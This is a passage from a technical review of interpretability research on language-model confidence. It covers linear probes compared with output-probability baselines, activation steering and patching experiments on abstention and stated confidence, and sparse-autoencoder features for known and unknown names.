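The probes beat the models' own labels by 25 to 38 percentage points. But the text-only classifiers, which never used the four models, also beat the models' labels by a wide margin, and the best one closed 65 to 83% of the gap, depending on the model. So most of the difference probably comes from training. The probes and text classifiers learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models were given written definitions and four examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this unequal access and note that other prompts might draw the same labels from the models.

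Hidden states contained more information than the surface wording. On 220 requests with misleading cues, such as a question that mentions "Current Stock" but already supplies the stock figure, the probes got all three labels right 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for the text classifiers.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasoned at length. The comparison has a similar problem of unequal training, because labels can teach a linear model the usual range of a statistic, while the language model has to get that range right without them. The paper's transfer method partly addresses this problem,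 since it beat the written answers without any labels for the statistic in question.

### What a better output baseline leaves unexplained

A probe's advantage often shrinks when the comparison includes output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the outputs. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that right answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates even when it gives a wrong or "unsure" answer. Because that information is already in the output probabilities, it is not hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' sense.

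How much hidden states add depends on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a baseline built from output information, for one Qwen and one Llama model. AUROC rose by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base. The second result is weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

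A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. P(True) is similar to the YES–NO margin, since both use the model's output probabilities when it judges a proposed answer. Yet the probe far outperformed P(True) for Gemma and Mistral and only slightly outperformed the margin on the logic problems.

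The type of task could account for some of this difference. The logic problems include everything the model needs to reach a verdict, whereas to answer a question about an obscure record label, the model has to retrieve a fact from its weights. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the three main models in *Inside-Out* answered the same kinds of questions and their gaps still ranged from 14% to 57%.

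Training may account for more of the probe's advantage, since the probe learned from labelled answers and the three output scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires hidden states to beat every possible external score. A classifier trained on the same labels could probably use the output probabilities better than any of those three scores, for example by combining P(True) under several prompt wordings with the answer's own probability. If the probe still outperformed this classifier by a similar margin, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

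Ashuach and colleagues found that when probes read only the question, another model's hidden states usually predict a model's success about as well as its own do. The same comparison could be made for ranking answers. If a probe on Llama's hidden states ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own, the 57% gap would be poor evidence that Gemma in particular knows facts it fails to state.

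## Interventions that test whether internal confidence drives behaviour

A probe can read confidence accurately from a hidden state even if the model's later layers don't use what the probe detects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at layer 15 separated the answerable questions in SelfAware from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered had hidden states slightly further to the "unanswerable" side, on average, than the ones it declined. The dataset may partly explain this, since its unanswerable questions include matters of taste, which a model can answer without saying anything false.

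A probe can read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose an early layer writes the same number into two entries of the hidden state, and the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second entry would predict the output perfectly, but changing that entry would have no effect. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe how its output responds.

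### Steering, patching and blocking attention

Activation steering adds a vector to a hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv, where v = (average high-confidence state) − (average low-confidence state).

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards low confidence. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, a state of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). Rana's moves between answer centroids, described earlier, were a form of steering.

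Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. If a model rates its confidence in one answer at 90% and in another at 20%, and copying a single state from the first run into the second raises the lower rating, that state contains something that influences ratings. Mean ablation replaces a state with an average over many runs, which removes information specific to the question. Attention blocking prevents one token position from attending to another, which stops information from moving directly from the second position to the first.

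Steering and patching show that changing an internal state can change the output. Ablating or blocking the state comes closer to showing that the model relies on it in normal use, though the output may hardly change if the model can produce it another way.

Any large enough change to a model's activations will affect what it writes, so a fair test needs controls. Adding a random vector of the same length shows whether the particular direction matters. Reversing the confidence vector should reverse the effect. Patching tests should include patches at neighbouring token positions and patches from donor runs with the same confidence as the recipient, since these could disturb the output without transferring any confidence. The confidence vector should also be derived from questions that aren't in the test.

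Steering vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare vectors at equal side effects. They measure these side effects as the change in next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are a token's probabilities without and with steering. If steering changes two probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02.

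### The best direction to read and the best direction to push

An intervention can fail simply because the researchers chose the wrong vector. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the average states of two groups, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how much states vary within each group. Suppose the groups differ by 1 in each of two entries, but the first entry has a variance of 4 within each group and the second a variance of 0.25. With λ = 0, the direction is (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), which gives the noisy first entry very little weight. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of the plain mean difference, (1, 1). Giving the noisy entry less weight improves the probe, but the model's later layers may respond to both entries.

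One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference used as a probe reached only 0.60 to 0.89. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases in a sweep over ten depths. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective.

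If steering along a probe's direction does nothing, the model may still use the information, and researchers should try steering along the mean difference before concluding that it doesn't. A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction either, because steering can have an effect even along a direction in which the model's activations rarely vary on their own.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

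*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes experiments on whether models abstain (decline to answer) because their confidence is low.

In Phase 1, researchers at Google DeepMind gave 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters) and Qwen (80 billion). They recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option and separately asked the models for a confidence label. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

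**Phase 2** repeated the questions with an added fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a modest gain given that it skipped more than half. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. However, most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained (confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

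Phase 3 used steering, which requires access to hidden states, so the researchers ran it only on Gemma. They built the steering vector from 25 questions on which the best option was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to at most 6% of the hidden state's typical length and tested it on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

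Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes. These figures imply that right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%, so about half of the additional answers were right.

In **Phase 4**, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

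1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained even when its measured confidence was far above the stated threshold. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a multiplier of 1 and no constant. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording, and the researchers used whichever of 20 paraphrases made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

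### Confidence or readiness to answer

Phase 3 shows that something in Gemma's hidden state controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the best option and the abstention option, so the vector could represent readiness to answer instead of an estimate of being right.

A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect of steering to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in how confidence translated into abstention. But Gemma always picked the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was the most probable. Steering could therefore hardly have changed how often it abstained without shifting the probabilities measured by the first route.

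Steering also raised the probability of the best real option, but some of that rise follows from the drop in abstaining, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Without steering, the best option averaged 0.37 and abstaining 0.25. If steering lowered abstaining to 0.05 without changing the relative odds of the other options, those options would share 0.95 instead of 0.75, and the best would rise to 0.47. A vector built from Phase 1 states, when the model could not abstain, would give a cleaner test. If that vector also changed abstention in Phase 2, the evidence that confidence drives abstention would be much stronger.

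The confidence labels provide some indirect support. In all four models, they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the calibrated probability, although they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that abstention depends on more than the relative probabilities of the options, but the evidence is correlational.

### Where stated confidence comes from

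A model asked for its confidence in an answer might work out the number only then, or it might retrieve an assessment it made earlier. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. The newline comes before the instructions, so Gemma must have computed any confidence represented there before it read the request.

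The researchers steered at several positions. In a separate test, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time.

| Position | Effect of steering | Confidence recovered by restoring the state |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | None | None |
| Newline after the answer | Strong, peaking at layers 21–25 | Partial, peaking at layer 25 |
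| Token after the newline | None | None |
| Final colon | Strong, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly complete, after layer 30 |

The newline affects the ratings at earlier layers than the final colon does, as expected if information moves from the newline to the colon. Ablating the state at either position also partly disrupted the ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline states between questions to test whether the newline holds an assessment of the answer or only a copy of it. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with the same confidence had much smaller effects. The state therefore transfers a level of confidence, but the swaps don't show what that confidence is based on, since familiarity with the subject would transfer in the same way.

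Blocking attention between tokens traced a route from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Preventing the final colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, roughly the same as a control block.

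These effects are modest, since about four fifths of the ratings remained after each block. With the original prompt, blocking the path from newline to colon had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information instead travelled through the instructions, which were more than a hundred tokens long. If so, the model could also have used the instruction tokens to process the answer and assess it on request. The experiments establish that Gemma retrieves a stored assessment, but they don't rule out further computation when it receives the request.

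The stored assessment contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while a linear probe of the newline state explained 38.0%. But the additional information did not make stated confidence better than average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

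Probes could also decode confidence and correctness at the token after the newline, where interventions had no effect. Probing alone would have given no reason to treat the two positions differently.

The main pattern recurred with a numerical scale, on mathematics and MMLU questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also largely held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. But ablating the newline had little effect in Magistral Small, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information in many places.

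### Stated confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models represent their stated confidence and their likely accuracy separately. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly in their base versions. They trained one probe to predict how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, from a prompt that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the model's stated confidence, from a prompt that asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem.

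For Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. Since a small cosine doesn't rule out shared information, Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% of its explanatory power.

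But the result depends on how one defines a direction. When Miao and Ungar used mean differences instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26, far above what two random directions would give in a space of this size. Given Sadeghi and Becker's results, mean differences may better identify the directions that influence the model. The two signals are better described as weakly related than as independent.

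When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination, but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states before the model had written anything. The change must therefore come from the different instructions or from preparation for the task.

They also steered stated confidence, using a vector that came from 11 versions of the rating prompt. Some versions told the model to be very cautious and others told it to trust its reasoning. The table shows average stated confidence on TriviaQA.

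| Model | Pushed down (α = −0.75) | No steering | Pushed up (α = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.5% | 56.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 60.6% | 67.8% |

Each contrast compared high and low ratings of the same question, which removes differences in difficulty and most of what could make the vector informative about accuracy. The vector largely reflects how confident the model was prompted to sound, so it unsurprisingly changes the ratings without any connection to the model's chance of being correct.

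Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question. On competition mathematics, this lowered the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The improvement shows that the probe makes good estimates and that steering can make the model report them. A program that displayed the probe's estimates directly would be calibrated about as well.

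These findings conflict less with Kumaran and colleagues' than they appear to, because the models gave their ratings at different times. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of answering correctly before they answered, while Gemma rated an answer it had given, drawing on a state that forms only after the answer. Asking the same model for a rating before and after it answers, and comparing both ratings with the accuracy direction, would show how much timing matters.

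### Features for known and unknown names

Another group of experiments concerns whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one such feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" but not on the correct names.

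Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model but tested them in the chat version, which sometimes responds that it lacks information. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player. The researchers used random features as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

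The pushes were about twice the length of the hidden state, compared with at most 6% of its length in the abstention experiments. Pushes that large take the model far outside its usual range. The opposite test, altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, sharply reduced refusals. This is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction.

Part of the mechanism involves some attention heads in the later layers that retrieve facts from the position of the name. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to that position. Steering had only a small effect on the model's explicit self-reports. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

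Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarised in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, adds a reason why such a system can fail. In Claude, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline. Recognising the name was apparently enough to trigger an answer, even though Claude had no correct paper to give. This account fits Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations, which also concern names the model has information about.

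The forum post describes similar interventions on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. One added 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan, but not for the invented Michael Batkin, to a prompt about Batkin's sport. At double strength, these features raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features cut it by about as much. A set this large would also include features that encode facts about Jordan, so the experiment provides little evidence about a general signal of recognition.

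*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a sharper split between detection and control in four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. A linear direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 on, but steering along it barely changed the models' behaviour and made fabrication worse. A different direction, linked to refusal, did change behaviour but detected invented names poorly. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20. Perfect detection so early in the network could reflect unfamiliar spelling, and the direction that detects best is often a poor choice for steering. Still, the result fits Llama's behaviour on unanswerable questions, where detection and abstention also diverged.

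Successful steering with a feature doesn't show that the model itself uses that feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits whether the model uses the two Gemma features. Ferrando and colleagues' change to the weights is the strongest evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-name direction. But the change applied to every layer, so it could also have removed other information that lies along the same direction.

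### From abstention to correct answers

Sadeghi and Becker tested which errors steering can prevent. They gave three models 4,000 PopQA questions and collected the most probable answer and five random samples for each. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was right and at most two samples matched the most probable answer, and confident if at least four samples matched it. They then pushed the models towards "unknown" and compared the result with a random push that had the same side effect.

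| Change in abstention (percentage points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random push | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering mostly removed wrong answers that the models were already close to abandoning. It removed few of the confident errors, which sampling agreement also misses. As in the Gemma experiment, the vector may partly represent a tendency to abstain, because the models already abstained on 57 to 78% of the questions, and those questions made up most of the examples that defined "unknown".

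Steering also did little to bring out correct answers that the models could sometimes produce. Among questions where the first answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right, the steering push corrected 11% for Llama and 3% each for Qwen and Gemma. The random push corrected 6% each for Llama and Qwen and 9% for Gemma. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, these differences are too small to interpret.

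The evidence is therefore strongest that internal states affect stated confidence. Steering, patching, swaps and ablation all support this link in Gemma 3 27B, and several of these methods support it in other models too. The most influential state forms just after the answer. Experiments with the confidence vector and the unknown-name feature show that internal states also affect abstention, but they have not separated low confidence from a general reluctance to answer.

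The link to correctness is the weakest. In Gemma 3 27B, hidden states just before the answer predicted whether it would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Interventions such as Rana's can produce right answers, but only if the person intervening already knows them. Changing a model's confidence mainly changes which answers it gives and how sure it sounds.
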